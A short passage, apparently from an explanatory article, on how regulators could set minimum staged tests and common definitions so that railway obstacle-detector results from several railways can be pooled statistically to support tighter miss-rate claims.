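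Even when developers argue their own safety case, regulators could prescribe a few staged tests as a minimum, including one with a person lying between the rails, and require developers to report every failed attempt as well as the final success. They could also define what counts as an encounter and a miss. Suppose ten railways run the same detector and each stages 30 encounters a year without a miss. Each railway's results alone can support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 9.5%, but the combined 300 encounters can support a claim that it is below 1%, provided that the tests are independent and resemble conditions on all ten lines. If each railway uses its own definition of a miss, regulators can't safely combine the results.
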